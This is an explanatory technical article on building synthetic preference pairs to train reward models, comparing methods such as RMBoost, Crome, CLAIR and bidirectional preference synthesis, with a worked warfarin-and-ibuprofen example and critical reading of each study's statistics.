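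| Version of the method | Question answering | Chat | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 67.97% | 90.23% | 77.34% |
| No aspect definitions | 63.67% | 88.28% | 75.78% |
| No filter | 67.41% | 89.06% | 77.34% |
| Existing response as the better one | 68.75% | 89.45% | 79.30% |

These differences are less certain than they look. Eleven of the twelve figures match a whole number of correct answers out of 256 (for example, 67.97% is 174 out of 256), which suggests that Shen and colleagues scored each reward model on 256 test pairs, although the full test sets contain between 1,272 and 83,629. With 256 pairs, an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of almost 3 percentage points, and each pair changes the result by 0.39 points. Comparing the versions by how many test pairs they got right is therefore more informative.

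### Collect prompts and define the aspects

The procedure starts with prompts, which need no labels. Suppose one is "I take warfarin. Can I take ibuprofen for a sore back?" Warfarin slows blood clotting and ibuprofen makes bleeding more likely, so a good answer has to be both useful and safe.

Next, the developer writes a guideline, which lists the aspects and defines each one. Shen and colleagues used these:

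| Task | Aspects |
|---|---|
| Question answering | Relevance and coherence; factuality and faithfulness; completeness |
| Chat | Honesty; truthfulness; faithfulness to the input; helpfulness; verbalised calibration |
| Summarisation | Coherence; accuracy; coverage |

The aspects' definitions are more specific than their names. In question answering, a response is complete if it has the direct answer and any supporting information included in a human-written reference answer. It is faithful if it agrees with the passages, though common-sense claims need no support. A summary has good coverage if someone who reads only the summary would not miss anything important about the situation. In chat, honesty means admitting uncertainty, and truthfulness means not making up facts.

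The chat list also contains flawed definitions. Faithfulness is defined as sticking to "the original press release", which makes no sense for most chat requests and was probably left over from another task. Verbalised calibration requires the assistant to end its response with a confidence percentage. Many users would find that odd, but a response without one counts as worse on this aspect, however good it is otherwise.

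None of the three lists includes safety. A model using the question-answering list could make its answer to the warfarin question less complete or factually wrong, but nothing in the list would direct it to the bleeding risk. A developer who wants the reward model to learn about such risks has to add safety as an aspect.

The new definition also needs a clear boundary, because an answer without a bleeding warning is both unsafe and incomplete. The developer could define safety as "warns of serious risks and says when to get medical help", and completeness as "gives the other information the person needs, such as an alternative painkiller". Without a clear boundary, a model asked to make the answer less complete might remove the warning, and the developer would record a safety edit as a completeness edit.

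Shen and colleagues tested whether definitions help by replacing them with general terms such as "good response" and "bad response". The reward model then got 11 fewer of the 256 test pairs right in question answering, 5 fewer in chat and 4 fewer in summarisation. Even the gap of 11 could be chance, since it would be statistically significant only if the two reward models disagreed on no more than about 25 pairs. But accuracy fell in all three tasks, and in question answering, adding synthetic pairs made without definitions to the existing pairs did not improve accuracy. Definitions also take very little effort to write, so there is good reason to include them.

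### Write the first response or reuse one

For question answering, the model plays a professor who teaches students to answer complex questions. The prompt contains the guideline, the question, the passages and the human-written reference answer. The model has to think through the task step by step, then write another good answer that is about as long as the reference but not copied from it. The prompts for chat and summarisation follow the same pattern without a reference answer.

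These prompts differ from the mathematical account of RMBoost, which treats the first response as an ordinary sample from the language model. A model prompted with the criteria and a request for a good response will probably write a better one than it would in normal use. The question-answering version also depends on human-written answers, so unlabelled questions alone are not enough.

For the warfarin question, the first response might be:

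It's best not to take ibuprofen with warfarin unless your doctor has approved it. Together they raise the risk of serious bleeding, especially in the stomach. Acetaminophen (paracetamol) is usually a safer painkiller for people on warfarin, but you should check the dose with your pharmacist, because regular use can strengthen warfarin's effect. If you've already taken ibuprofen, you should get medical help if you notice black stools or bleeding that won't stop.

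The developer can skip this step by taking an existing response and always treating it as the better one. Shen and colleagues tested this with human-written responses for question answering and summarisation, and with language-model responses from UltraFeedback for chat. The reward model got 2 more pairs right in question answering and 5 more in summarisation, but 2 fewer in chat. These differences are too small to show that reusing responses improves accuracy.

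Reusing an existing response as half of a pair saves one of the two generation calls and lets a developer turn any collection of example answers into preference pairs. But if people wrote every preferred response and a language model wrote every rejected one, the reward model could learn to penalise whatever marks a text as machine-written.

### Choose "better" or "worse"

Shen and colleagues publish the full prompts only for making the second response worse. For the opposite case, they say they call the two prompts in reverse order and change a few words. This seems to mean the model first writes a poor response and then improves it.

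A developer who starts from responses of mixed quality can use the quality of each one to decide whether to generate a better or worse version. Petukhova and Kochmar (2026), in *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation*, adapted RMBoost and related methods to tutors that help students correct mistakes in maths. They started with MRBench, a dataset of tutor responses that people had rated on eight qualities. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote improved versions of responses that fell short on any of four important qualities, and worse versions of those with top ratings on all four.

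They did not ask for improvements in factual accuracy, because a response that is already correct cannot become more correct. Similarly, the warfarin answer above already warns about bleeding, so a model told to make it safer has little to add and might pad it with unnecessary warnings. Making the answer less safe is easier, because the model can weaken or remove the bleeding warning.

However, generating only worse versions means that no synthetic response is better than the first one, so the training data has no pairs in which an excellent response is preferred to a good one.

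### Ask for the rewrite

The second prompt repeats the guideline, the question and any supporting material, and adds the first response, labeled as the good response. The model then selects a few aspects from the guideline and writes another response that is worse than the good one on those aspects. The developer does not specify which aspects to choose, how many, or how much worse to make the response.

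If the model chose safety, it might write:

It's best not to take ibuprofen with warfarin unless your doctor has approved it. Acetaminophen (paracetamol) is usually a safer painkiller for people on warfarin, but it's a good idea to ask your pharmacist about the dose, because regular use can strengthen warfarin's effect.

If it chose completeness:

It's best not to take ibuprofen with warfarin unless your doctor has approved it. Together they raise the risk of serious bleeding, especially in the stomach. If you've already taken ibuprofen, black stools or bleeding that won't stop need medical help.

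The first rewrite doesn't mention bleeding. The second keeps the warning but offers no way to treat the pain. Both are much shorter than the original (39 and 44 words, compared with 69), so a reward model could rank both pairs correctly by preferring the longer answer.

A real example from Shen and colleagues has the same feature. A Reddit user thinks a towing company overcharged their parents. The first summary explains that the parents had already called AAA, a roadside assistance service, and that a police officer made them move the car while they waited. The worse summary is 17 words shorter and leaves out both facts, which are central to the complaint. Shen and colleagues describe it as worse on coverage and accuracy. It clearly covers less, but the post supports every statement that remains, so it is hard to see what became less accurate.

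Developers can also control the size and variety of the edits. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open language model from Switzerland, includes a prompt that requires significant, obvious damage. Obvious damage makes a wrong label less likely, but it also produces easy pairs, which are already plentiful in existing preference data. The prompt also lists earlier edits to the response and requires the model to choose a kind of damage it has not used yet, such as wrong facts, missing parts, poor organisation or misplaced confidence. RMBoost has no such rule. Without one, a model might mostly damage completeness, since deleting a sentence is easier than inventing a plausible error.

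### Record what the model changed

RMBoost's prompt tells the model to select aspects but return only the new response, so the finished pair has a label but no record of which aspects the model selected. In the towing example, a reader has to compare the two summaries to work out which aspects changed, and may not reach the same answer as Shen and colleagues.

Adding a few lines to the end of the prompt would fix this:

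> Before you write the new response, name each aspect you will make worse, using its name from the guideline. For each one, say which part of the good response you will change and how. Return the aspects, the changes and the new response in separate fields.

The two warfarin pairs would then come with these records:

| Label of the new response | Aspect | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| Worse | Safety | Removed the bleeding risk and the signs that call for medical help |
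| Worse | Completeness | Removed the alternative painkiller and the advice about its dose |

It is probably better for the developer to choose the aspect at random and write it into the prompt. The record of the aspect then doesn't depend on the model's own account, and each aspect gets about the same number of pairs. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) takes this approach. Its prompt names one attribute to damage, and the model returns an analysis of the original response, a plan for the edit and the new response.

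Either kind of record describes only the intended edit, which may have failed or changed another aspect too. But the developer can use the record to check each pair against its stated purpose, and can later remove all the pairs for an aspect that turns out to be unhelpful.

### Filter the pairs with an AI judge

If the chosen label was "worse", the first response is the winner, and if it was "better", the second one is. Shen and colleagues then give an AI judge the same guideline and both responses. The judge paraphrases the task, compares the responses on each aspect with a one-sentence explanation, and decides whether the first response is better overall, the second is better, or they are the same. They keep the pair in the dataset only if this overall verdict matches the chosen label.

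This filter removed about 25% of RMBoost's pairs but less than 5% of the pairs from RLCD, the method with contrasting prompts. Shen and colleagues suggest that RLCD's pairs are easier to judge because RLCD changes one aspect at a time. But this explanation doesn't match the RLCD prompts in their appendix, which list every aspect and, for a bad response, require a flaw in at least one of them.

A more likely explanation is the size of the difference between the responses. For chat, RLCD prompts the model for a response "that a good LLM will not generate". RMBoost takes a good response and makes it worse in a few respects. Some of those edits will be small enough for the judge to rate the responses as the same, and the filter then drops the pair even though its label is correct.

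Even without ties, a drop of about 25% could come mostly from bad edits or mostly from a bad judge. If the two make independent errors, here is what would happen to 100 pairs in two opposite cases:

| | Edits 90% correct, judge 80% correct | Edits 80% correct, judge 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs dropped | 26 | 26 |
| Correctly labelled pairs dropped | 18 | 8 |
| Wrongly labelled pairs kept | 2 | 2 |
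| Label noise after filtering | 2.7% | 2.7% |

The filter drops the same number of pairs and leaves the same label noise in both cases, but with the weaker judge, most of the pairs it drops are good.

Results from the maths tutoring study better fit the case where the edits are good and the judge is weak. Petukhova and Kochmar had two people each check a sample of about 126 synthetic pairs, and the checkers agreed with 97% and 92% of the intended labels. AI judges, tested on 337 pairs of existing tutor responses, matched human verdicts only 58% to 66% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4, which had written the edits, reached 66% at best as a judge.

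That comparison exaggerates the gap. The existing responses were mostly close in quality, while the synthetic sample included pairs with one plainly poor response. The annotators also knew the intended label and only had to say whether they agreed. A judge would surely score above 66% on deliberate edits. Even so, some of the pairs a filter removes may be good.

Systematic errors would do more harm than random ones. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), researchers planted errors in strong answers, such as a crucial omission or a swapped name. Language models then revised the answers with or without user feedback. Revisions made without feedback fixed the planted error less often, yet an AI judge consistently preferred them for all four kinds of error when the larger revising model wrote them. These revisions may have been better in other ways, but the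 judge evidently gave the planted error too little weight.

A judge with this weakness might prefer the warfarin answer without its bleeding warning because it is concise. The filter would then throw out the pair. If this happened often, the filter would remove the examples that could train a reward model to detect missing warnings.

RMBoost's judge already gives verdicts on individual aspects, which can help locate the problem, but the filter uses only the overall verdict. Suppose the developer requested a less safe answer. If the judge finds the new version less safe but better overall, the edit worked, but the judge gave safety less weight than the label implies. If the judge finds both versions equally safe, either the edit failed or the judge missed the difference, and a person needs to check.

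*What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark for research ideas written by language models, includes a useful test of the judge itself. The judge compares an original text with a version that has a subtle defect, and separately with a version that rewords the same passage without harming it. It sees each pair in both orders. The test score is

share of comparisons the original wins against the defect − share it wins against the rewording

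For the warfarin answer, one version would omit the bleeding warning and another would reword it. If the original won 80% of comparisons with the version missing the warning and 10% with the reworded one, the score would be 0.70, and the judge would be responding to the missing warning. If it won 80% and 75%, the score would be only 0.05, and the judge would mostly be reacting to any change in the text. In the benchmark's check, on 20 cases for each of three dimensions, every comparison with a harmless rewording was a tie, so rewording alone did not sway that judge.

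Skipping the filter made little difference to RMBoost's results. The reward model got one or two fewer pairs right in question answering, three fewer in chat and the same number in summarisation. This is somewhat surprising, since the filter cut label noise from 10% or 20% to below 3%. The test may have been too small to show the benefit, or the existing pairs in the mix may have hidden it. The filter may also have removed close pairs that would have been useful. Shen and colleagues consider the step optional when computing power is limited.

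People could label a sample of both kept and dropped pairs to find out which of the two cases in the table is closer to the truth. The sample doesn't need to be large. If they label 200 edited pairs and find errors in about 10%, the true error rate is probably between 6% and 14%.

The remaining pairs go into training alongside existing ones. Shen and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of synthetic and existing pairs, and after filtering, synthetic pairs made up 30% to 50% of the total. In a small trial on question answering, using seven synthetic pairs for every existing one could make the reward model less accurate.

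### What the procedure costs

RMBoost needs two language model calls for each pair, or three with the filter. It uses about 30% more tokens than RLCD, but the total is still small. At OpenAI's bulk prices from around April 2024, generating the data with GPT-4 cost $41 for question answering and $149 for summarisation, compared with $1.64 and $5.71 with GPT-3.5. For about 25 times the price, a Gemini-Nano-1 reward model trained on the GPT-4 data got 7 more of 256 test pairs right in question answering and 2 more in summarisation than one trained on the GPT-3.5 data.

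The same work would usually cost less today, although an exact comparison is impossible because Shen and colleagues give neither the version of GPT-4 nor the number of tokens. OpenAI's *Pricing* page still lists the original GPT-4 at $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, and GPT-4 Turbo at $10 and $30. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, gives the prices of OpenAI's two newest models, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* gives the price of a much cheaper one, GPT-6 Luna. If the token counts and the bulk discount stayed the same, the costs would be roughly:

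| Model | Input / output price per million tokens | Question answering | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, April 2024 | $10–30 / $30–60 | $41 | $149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $11–55 | $40–198 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | $3–14 | $10–50 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | Under $1 | Under $3 |

The ranges are wide because they cover both versions of GPT-4 and any split between input and output tokens. Newer models may write long chains of reasoning before they answer, which would add output tokens.

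Repeated text has become cheaper too. For GPT-6.1 Sol, OpenAI charges $0.10 per million input tokens for text reused from an earlier request, instead of $2. RMBoost's prompts put the instructions and the guideline before the question, so every call for a given task begins with the same text. A longer, more careful guideline would therefore add little to the cost.

At these prices, the main expense is human time. If a person takes two minutes to check a pair and earns $30 an hour, checking 200 pairs costs $200, which is more than it cost to generate the whole summarisation dataset with GPT-4.

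### Choose the aspects and test them

Shen and colleagues acknowledge that RMBoost assumes the people writing the prompts know every criterion in advance. If they leave one out, the generating model has no instruction to vary it, and the reward model can learn about it only from the existing pairs. Edits may also change the missing criterion by accident. A developer who left out safety might ask for a more complete answer about warfarin, get one that unsafely recommends ibuprofen, and label it as better.

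The criteria can come from people's choices between responses. Petukhova and Kochmar began with MRBench's eight qualities and their own guesses about how much each one matters. Four annotators then compared pairs of responses, discussed their choices, and agreed on six ranked aspects, with factual correctness first.

The discussion brought out criteria that the original ratings had missed. In one dialogue, a student gives 99 as the value of 6 × 9 + 2. The weighted ratings favoured a response that explained the order of operations. The annotators preferred "Great try! What was your first step?", because it led the student to find the mistake. The original ratings had no way to distinguish this kind of guidance from a detailed explanation. (The annotators had degrees in computer science or language processing, so teachers might have chosen differently.)

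A developer with labelled pairs can automate part of this search. *OpenRubrics* (2025) has a language model infer criteria from responses that people preferred and rejected. It then keeps a set of criteria only if a model that uses them reproduces the human labels. This filters out criteria that sound sensible but don't explain people's choices. But it can't find a risk that never affected a label, and a criterion such as "gives more detail" could pass because people tend to choose longer answers.

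The aspects also need to be distinct. For *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a later version of the Swiss model, an AI judge rated more than six million responses on four aspects, with a separate request for each. The correlations between the ratings were 0.84 to 0.92, so their average was close to a single measure of quality. Responses that are good in one aspect may tend to be good in the others, or the judge may have rated overall quality each time instead of the requested aspect.

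Targeted edits can distinguish between these explanations. The warfarin answer without an alternative painkiller still contains the full bleeding warning, so its completeness rating should fall while its safety rating stays about the same. If both ratings fall equally, the judge isn't rating the two aspects separately, and its verdicts on individual aspects are of little use for filtering.

The last test is whether pairs for a given aspect improve the reward model. Petukhova and Kochmar trained a small reward model (Qwen2.5-0.5B) on pairs ranked by MRBench's ratings, then added one group of synthetic pairs at a time. They measured accuracy on 414 pairs with human verdicts:

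| Synthetic pairs added | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 68% |
| Better at addressing the student's core misunderstanding | 74% |
| Better at identifying and locating the mistake | 74% |
| Less clear and coherent | 73% |
| Clearer and more coherent | 69% |
| Reveals the answer | 67% |
| All groups together | 69% |

These results suggest that one well-chosen aspect helps more than all of them together, and that the direction of the edit matters too. But Petukhova and Kochmar tried more than a dozen mixes on the same 414 pairs, so the best results are probably partly luck. They also found almost no benefit with two larger reward models. Adding the pairs about locating the mistake raised both from 69% to 70%, while adding those about the core misunderstanding left one at 69% and lowered the other to 68%.

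A developer running this kind of test should choose the aspects using one set of human-labelled pairs and measure the result on another. The second set should include pairs labelled by people who hadn't seen the guideline, along with the reasons they gave. If these people keep mentioning something that no aspect covers, the guideline is missing a criterion.

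## Making sure the pair differs in quality and not only in style

A reward model can learn the wrong feature from an edited pair even when the pair's label is right. The difference in length between the warfarin answer and its two damaged versions is one example. Editing leaves other traces too, such as a phrase the editing model overuses, an awkward join where it cut a sentence, or an error that a reader could spot without understanding the question. If a trace falls on the same side of most pairs, the reward model can learn to predict the label from that trace instead of from accuracy.

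### How an editor's habits become shortcuts

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, tested what happens when the preferred or the rejected response always comes from the same model. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Each pair combined one of the model's own responses with one from another model. When either response could be the preferred one, the trained model averaged 29.4 on three benchmarks. The average was 23.4 when its own responses were always preferred and 15.9 when they were always rejected.

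He et al. suspect that responses from a single model share superficial patterns, which the model in training can use to tell winners from losers. Another likely cause of the lowest score is that DPO was, in that case, pushing the model away from everything it normally writes. The experiment didn't identify the patterns or involve a reward model, but its setup resembles a dataset in which one editor wrote every losing response.

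Generating both better and worse versions of a response, as RMBoost does, keeps signs of editing from predicting the label, provided the edited version wins half the time. A reward model can still pick up on differences between improved and damaged responses other than quality, because improving a response often means adding text and damaging it often means cutting text.

Asking a model to refine its answer does not always make the answer better. *PopAlign* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared six ways to build a pair without a judge and then checked samples of the labels. When a model first planned how to write a good or bad answer, GPT-4 agreed with 91.5% of the labels. When a model refined its own first answer, GPT-4 preferred the refined version only 55.5% of the time, and PairRM, a public reward model, preferred it 50.5% of the time. The refined answers that lost were often too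 long and detailed. A reward model trained on such pairs would learn little about quality and could easily learn to prefer longer answers.

Wang and colleagues recommend mixing all six methods, so that no single trace marks the winner in every pair. A model trained with DPO on the mix predicted 70.3% of UltraFeedback's test labels, compared with 62.3% for one trained on pairs from contrasting prompts. The mix contained six pairs for every prompt, so some of the gain may come from more data. Mixing also can't remove a trace that all the methods share.

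### Change as little as possible

The simplest precaution is to ask for a small edit. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues aimed for this with CLAIR (contrastive learning from AI revisions), in which GPT-4 Turbo revised Llama's responses. They always counted the revision as the winner, without using a judge.

They used two measures of how closely the responses match. Jaccard similarity is the share of a pair's distinct tokens that appear in both responses. Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one response into the other. For "Paris has 2 restaurants" and "Paris has 3 restaurants", three of the five distinct words appear in both, so the Jaccard similarity is 60%, and the Levenshtein distance is 1. Both measures ignore meaning, so they would give the same results if the changed character didn't affect whether the sentence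 was true.

The table compares four datasets built from the same prompts. The last two columns show how much training on each dataset changed the score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of questions with known answers. The model scored 41.45% before this training. APO-zero is a variant of DPO that explicitly makes winning responses more likely and losing ones less likely.

| How the pairs were made | Jaccard | Levenshtein | Change with DPO | Change with APO-zero |
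|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo revises Llama's response (CLAIR) | 43% | 1,108 | +0.55 | +7.65 |
| GPT-4 Turbo judges two Llama responses | 39% | 1,258 | +4.00 | +4.65 |
| GPT-4 Turbo writes the winner from scratch | 24% | 1,607 | −5.00 | −1.70 |
| Existing judged pairs from other models | 18% | 1,203 | +1.10 | +0.80 |

In both CLAIR and the dataset with winners written from scratch, Llama wrote the losing responses and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the winning ones. Of the two, only CLAIR, in which GPT-4 Turbo revised Llama's text, improved the model. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues take this as evidence that models trained on unmatched responses learn from irrelevant differences between them.

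The evidence that editing beats judging is weaker. With DPO, the judged Llama pairs did better than CLAIR on this version of the benchmark and about equally well on a later one. Each figure also comes from the best of 18 checkpoints, chosen by its score on the benchmark itself.

CLAIR's edits are also far from minimal. A distance of 1,108 characters is roughly 180 words of changes. In one example, Llama's response miscounts the Parisian restaurants in a table as two, and GPT-4 Turbo corrects the number to three. It also adds a remark about Paris as a "culinary capital" and drops the closing question to the user. The request for a more engaging response probably contributed to these extra changes. The pair gives a reward model no information about which of the changes made the response better.

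A stricter prompt could name one flaw, require the rest of the text to stay word for word, and ask for a replacement of equal length instead of a deletion. For the warfarin answer, an unsafe version might then be:

It's best not to take ibuprofen with warfarin unless your doctor has approved it. Both are sold under several brand names, so it's important to read the packet carefully. Acetaminophen (paracetamol) is usually safer for people on warfarin, but regular use can strengthen warfarin's effect, so you should check the dose with your pharmacist. If your back is still sore after a few days, you could try a warm compress or gentle stretching.

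This version has the same number of words as the original, so length can't explain the label. The advice about stretching makes the answer slightly more helpful, though, so the edit doesn't completely isolate the intended difference.

### Aim for a moderate difference in quality

An edit can also be so small that people barely notice the difference, and some labels will then be wrong. But a reward model learns little from a pair whose difference is glaring. To look for the best gap, He et al. had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct score responses from 0 to 9. They then built three datasets of equal size from pairs whose scores differed by 1 point, by 2 or 3, and by 4 or more.

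Models trained on gaps of 2 or 3 points did best, and at least in this setting, gaps that were too wide did more harm than gaps that were too narrow. On average, the best models scored 1.3 points higher than those trained on 1-point gaps and 5.4 points higher than those trained on the widest gaps. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, the widest gaps lowered scores by 11.8 points and the narrowest by only 0.2.

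The winner's quality also mattered. Among pairs with similar gaps, those whose winner scored 8 or 9 gave results 9.35 points better than those whose winner scored 6 or less. When He and colleagues improved one dataset step by step, choosing pairs with moderate gaps raised the average by 0.45 points, and choosing pairs with high-scoring winners raised it by a further 1.36.

For a developer who generates pairs by editing, this suggests starting from a strong response and damaging it slightly, whereas the *Apertus* prompt requires obvious damage. But the experiment used unedited responses and trained language models with DPO. The gaps also depend on the judge. If it scores long answers higher, a 2-point gap may mostly reflect a difference in length.

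### Edit one attribute at a time and add ties

Crome, the Google DeepMind method from *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, combines narrow edits with pairs that have no winner. It divides a response's attributes into two groups. Causal attributes, such as accuracy and relevance, make the response a better or worse answer to the question. Spurious attributes, such as length, merely tend to accompany better answers in the data. The method assumes that the true reward R* for a response A to a question Q depends only on the question and the causal attributes C(A):

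R*(Q, A) = f(Q, C(A))

Nobody could list every spurious attribute, so Crome doesn't require a list. It edits only causal attributes and uses ties to discourage the reward model from relying on anything else. The procedure starts from about 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs:

1. For each question, Gemini 2.0 Flash names the five attributes that matter most, weights them, and lists elements that would raise or lower each one.
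2. It writes five improved versions of the losing response and five damaged versions of the winning one, changing one attribute each time. Each new version forms a pair with its original.
3. A language model checks whether the named attribute changed noticeably and everything else stayed the same.
4. The researchers take pairs of responses, both original and edited, attach an unrelated question, and label each pair a tie.
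5. A reward model trained on the original data scores the new pairs. The researchers keep only those on which it was unsure or wrong.

For step 4, they might pair the question "How do I repot an orchid?" with the original warfarin answer and a damaged version of it. Neither response answers the question, so the two should tie, even if one is longer or better formatted. These ties take little work to create because they need no new responses.

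Training then minimises a combined loss. If d is the gap between the scores of two tied responses, the loss is

sum over ordinary pairs of −log sigmoid(r(better) − r(worse))
+ λ · sum over tied pairs of −½ [log sigmoid(d) + log sigmoid(−d)]

The researchers set the weight λ to 1. They print a minus sign before the second sum, presumably a typo, since it would reward large gaps between the scores of tied responses. The loss on a tied pair is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2.

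Training on a tie between two irrelevant answers may not help with relevant ones. Suppose a reward model scores a response by its relevance plus a bonus for length. Both warfarin answers are irrelevant to the orchid question, so any gap between their scores comes from the bonus, and training on the tie pushes the bonus towards zero. But suppose the model gives the bonus only to relevant answers. It already scores the two answers equally under the orchid question, so the tie changes nothing, and the model still favors length among relevant answers. The researchers' example is that bullet points should earn a reward only when the content is relevant, which is compatible with this second kind of model.

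The filter in step 5 can raise label noise because it discards an edited pair if the old reward model gives the intended label a probability of about 80% or more. Suppose 10 of 100 edits failed, and the old model is confidently right on 60% of the other 90. The filter removes 54 good pairs and probably keeps all 10 bad ones, so label noise rises from 10% to 22%. The check in step 3 therefore has to catch most failed edits before filtering. Filtering leaves roughly a quarter of the new pairs, and the final dataset is about 3.5 times as large as the original.

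### How much Crome improved accuracy

The researchers compared Crome with plain training and with RRM, an earlier method that adds pairs by reusing responses to other questions. Their main test was RewardBench, a collection of preference pairs in four categories. These are the percentages of pairs ranked correctly by a model based on Gemma-2-9B, which reads both responses together and predicts the winner:

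| Test | Plain | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench average | 81.22 | 82.54 | 87.84 |
| Chat | 97.90 | 97.12 | 97.54 |
| Chat-Hard | 63.64 | 71.05 | 72.30 |
| Safety | 77.48 | 74.70 | 87.14 |
| Reasoning | 85.88 | 87.27 | 94.39 |
| reWordBench | 59.97 | 64.68 | 72.71 |
| UltraFeedback validation | 74.55 | 75.20 | 74.02 |

Crome beat RRM by 5.3 points on RewardBench, far more than the variation of about 0.1 points across three training runs. Most of the lead comes from safety, where Crome gained 12.4 points, and reasoning, where it gained 7.1. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, which resemble the training data, Crome did worse than both alternatives. We would expect this if plain training exploits shortcuts that work on UltraFeedback and fail elsewhere, but the difference is small.

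reWordBench tests this more directly. It alters RewardBench pairs in ways that should not affect the verdict, such as paraphrasing them, adding typos, or putting the comment "# bad" after each line of the better program. (The benchmark was not public, so the Crome team rebuilt it from its description.) Crome beat RRM on 21 of 23 alterations. Its average lead was 8.0 points, but it already led by 5.3 on the unaltered pairs, so only about a third of the lead reflects greater resistance to the alterations.

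Results varied more across the six settings, which combined three base models with two types of reward model. Crome's average lead over RRM ranged from 1.1 to 5.5 points. It beat RRM on safety in every setting, by at least 6.5 points, but fell behind on Chat-Hard in three settings, by 1.0 to 3.3 points. Those losses are hard to reconcile with the theory behind Crome, because Chat-Hard includes pairs in which the worse answer was designed to look attractive, and resistance to style should help in judging them.

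Some of the improvement may come from Gemini's knowledge of safety and reasoning. RRM reuses old responses, whereas Crome trains on new text from a strong model. When the researchers used the weaker Gemma-3-27B to write the edits, Crome's lead over RRM shrank from 5.3 points to 2.6, and Crome again lost on Chat-Hard. They correctly point out that a lead remained, but about half of the original lead depended on the editor. A comparison with ordinary multi-aspect edits from the same Gemini model would show how much the one-attribute rule contributes.

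The evidence for the ties is clearer. The researchers trained one version on the edits alone and three with different kinds of tie, and all three beat the edits-only version on both RewardBench and reWordBench. Ties with an unrelated question gave the best RewardBench average. Rewriting the losing response to match the winner's content while keeping its own style, then labelling the two a tie, gave the best reWordBench result. Both answers are then relevant, which addresses the weakness of the orchid example, but the rewriting model doesn't always match the content. The third kind of tie pairs a response with its paraphrase, which can change the meaning. Crome also did better at picking the best of N responses, including for jailbreak prompts.

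### Does an edit change only one attribute?

Crome's theoretical argument assumes an ideal dataset, in which each edit flips one causal attribute and leaves every spurious one unchanged. Length, for example, is then the same for both responses in a pair, so it can't explain the label. Under this and several other simplifications, such as treating every attribute as either present or absent, the number of pairs needed for a given precision grows with the logarithm of the number of attributes. Going from 100 attributes to 10,000 would only about double the number of pairs needed.

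In real edits, changing a causal attribute can also change spurious ones, as when a clearer response is also longer. The researchers acknowledge this problem and add ties partly to address it, but the mathematical result leaves it out.

The worked example shows how easily an edit to one attribute changes others. The user asks for a table of two causes of global warming, and Gemini lists accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness as the relevant attributes. The instructions require the attributes to be mutually exclusive, but Gemini lists an explanation of how each cause warms the planet under accuracy, completeness and clarity. To make the winning response less clear, it deletes the sentence about greenhouse gases trapping heat, which also makes the response shorter and less complete. To make the losing response more accurate, it adds explanations and removes a stray reference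 to "Table 1", which was a flaw in clarity and format.

The automatic check approved both edits and rejected only one of the ten in the example, an attempt to make the losing response more concise. This sort of spillover does limited harm to a reward model that gives one overall score, because the damaged response is worse. It does more harm if a developer uses the pair to train a separate score for clarity. In either case, the model could still learn to use the change in length as a shortcut.

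### Keep the responses and change the prompt

*Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) deals with style in another way, by training on the same pair of responses under two prompts that reverse which one should win. Suppose a prompt asks for two bullet points, and the model writes a good answer with three. A corrected version with two should win. If the prompt had asked for three, the original should win instead.

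This makes it useless to judge the responses without reading the prompt. If a model ignored the prompt and scored the correction higher by d, its loss on the two comparisons would be −log sigmoid(d) − log sigmoid(−d), which is lowest when d is zero. This sum is twice the loss on one of Crome's tied pairs. Here, though, the model can reduce the loss further by learning which response suits which prompt.

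Qwen3-4B, a small model, wrote 6,000 answers to 2,000 prompts with checkable requirements. Of these answers, 2,428 met at least half of the requirements but not all of them. Qwen then tried to correct its answers using hints from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and succeeded in 1,443 cases. Gemini then looked for failed answers that would be right for a different request. It excluded those with factual errors, unsafe content or missing material, wrote a new prompt for each of the rest, and checked the result. This added 282 reversed pairs.

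The researchers trained the small model with DPO, then tested it on 146 new sets of two responses and two prompts. After training on corrections alone, it ranked the responses correctly 99.3% of the time under the original prompts but only 6.8% of the time under the new ones. It had evidently learned to prefer corrected answers even under prompts that required something else. With the reversed pairs, it reached 100% under the original prompts and 62.3% under the new ones, which is a large improvement but not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

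Extra data alone doesn't explain the change. Adding 282 duplicates of ordinary pairs left accuracy under the new prompts at 6.8%, and mechanically reversing the broken requirement raised it only to 32.9%. The reversed pairs also limited the increase in response length, a familiar side effect. On a test of instruction following, training on corrections alone increased the average response from 1,584 tokens to 5,920, while training with the reversed pairs increased it to 2,565.

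The method suits traits that are faults for one user but that another might want. The incomplete warfarin answer, for example, would be right for someone who asks about the danger of ibuprofen and says they don't need an alternative, but no sensible request would make it right to leave out the bleeding risk. Developers can therefore use reversed pairs for length, format, language and coverage, but they need other methods for accuracy and safety. The experiments used only DPO, so how much a separate reward model would gain is still unknown.

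### Search for the reward model's own mistakes

A developer who already has a reward model can look for responses it misjudges. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) automates this search with REFORM, a method that needs no list of aspects or suspected shortcuts.

To find good responses with low scores, REFORM uses a language model trained to write responses that people prefer. At each step, the search picks one of the model's most likely next tokens that gives the text so far a low reward, with an adjustment to keep it fluent. To find bad responses with high scores, REFORM uses a language model trained on reversed labels and picks tokens that raise the reward. It keeps a good response if it scores below the losing response in the original pair, and a bad one if it scores above the winning response. REFORM then uses these responses to form new pairs with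 the correct order and retrains the reward model from scratch.

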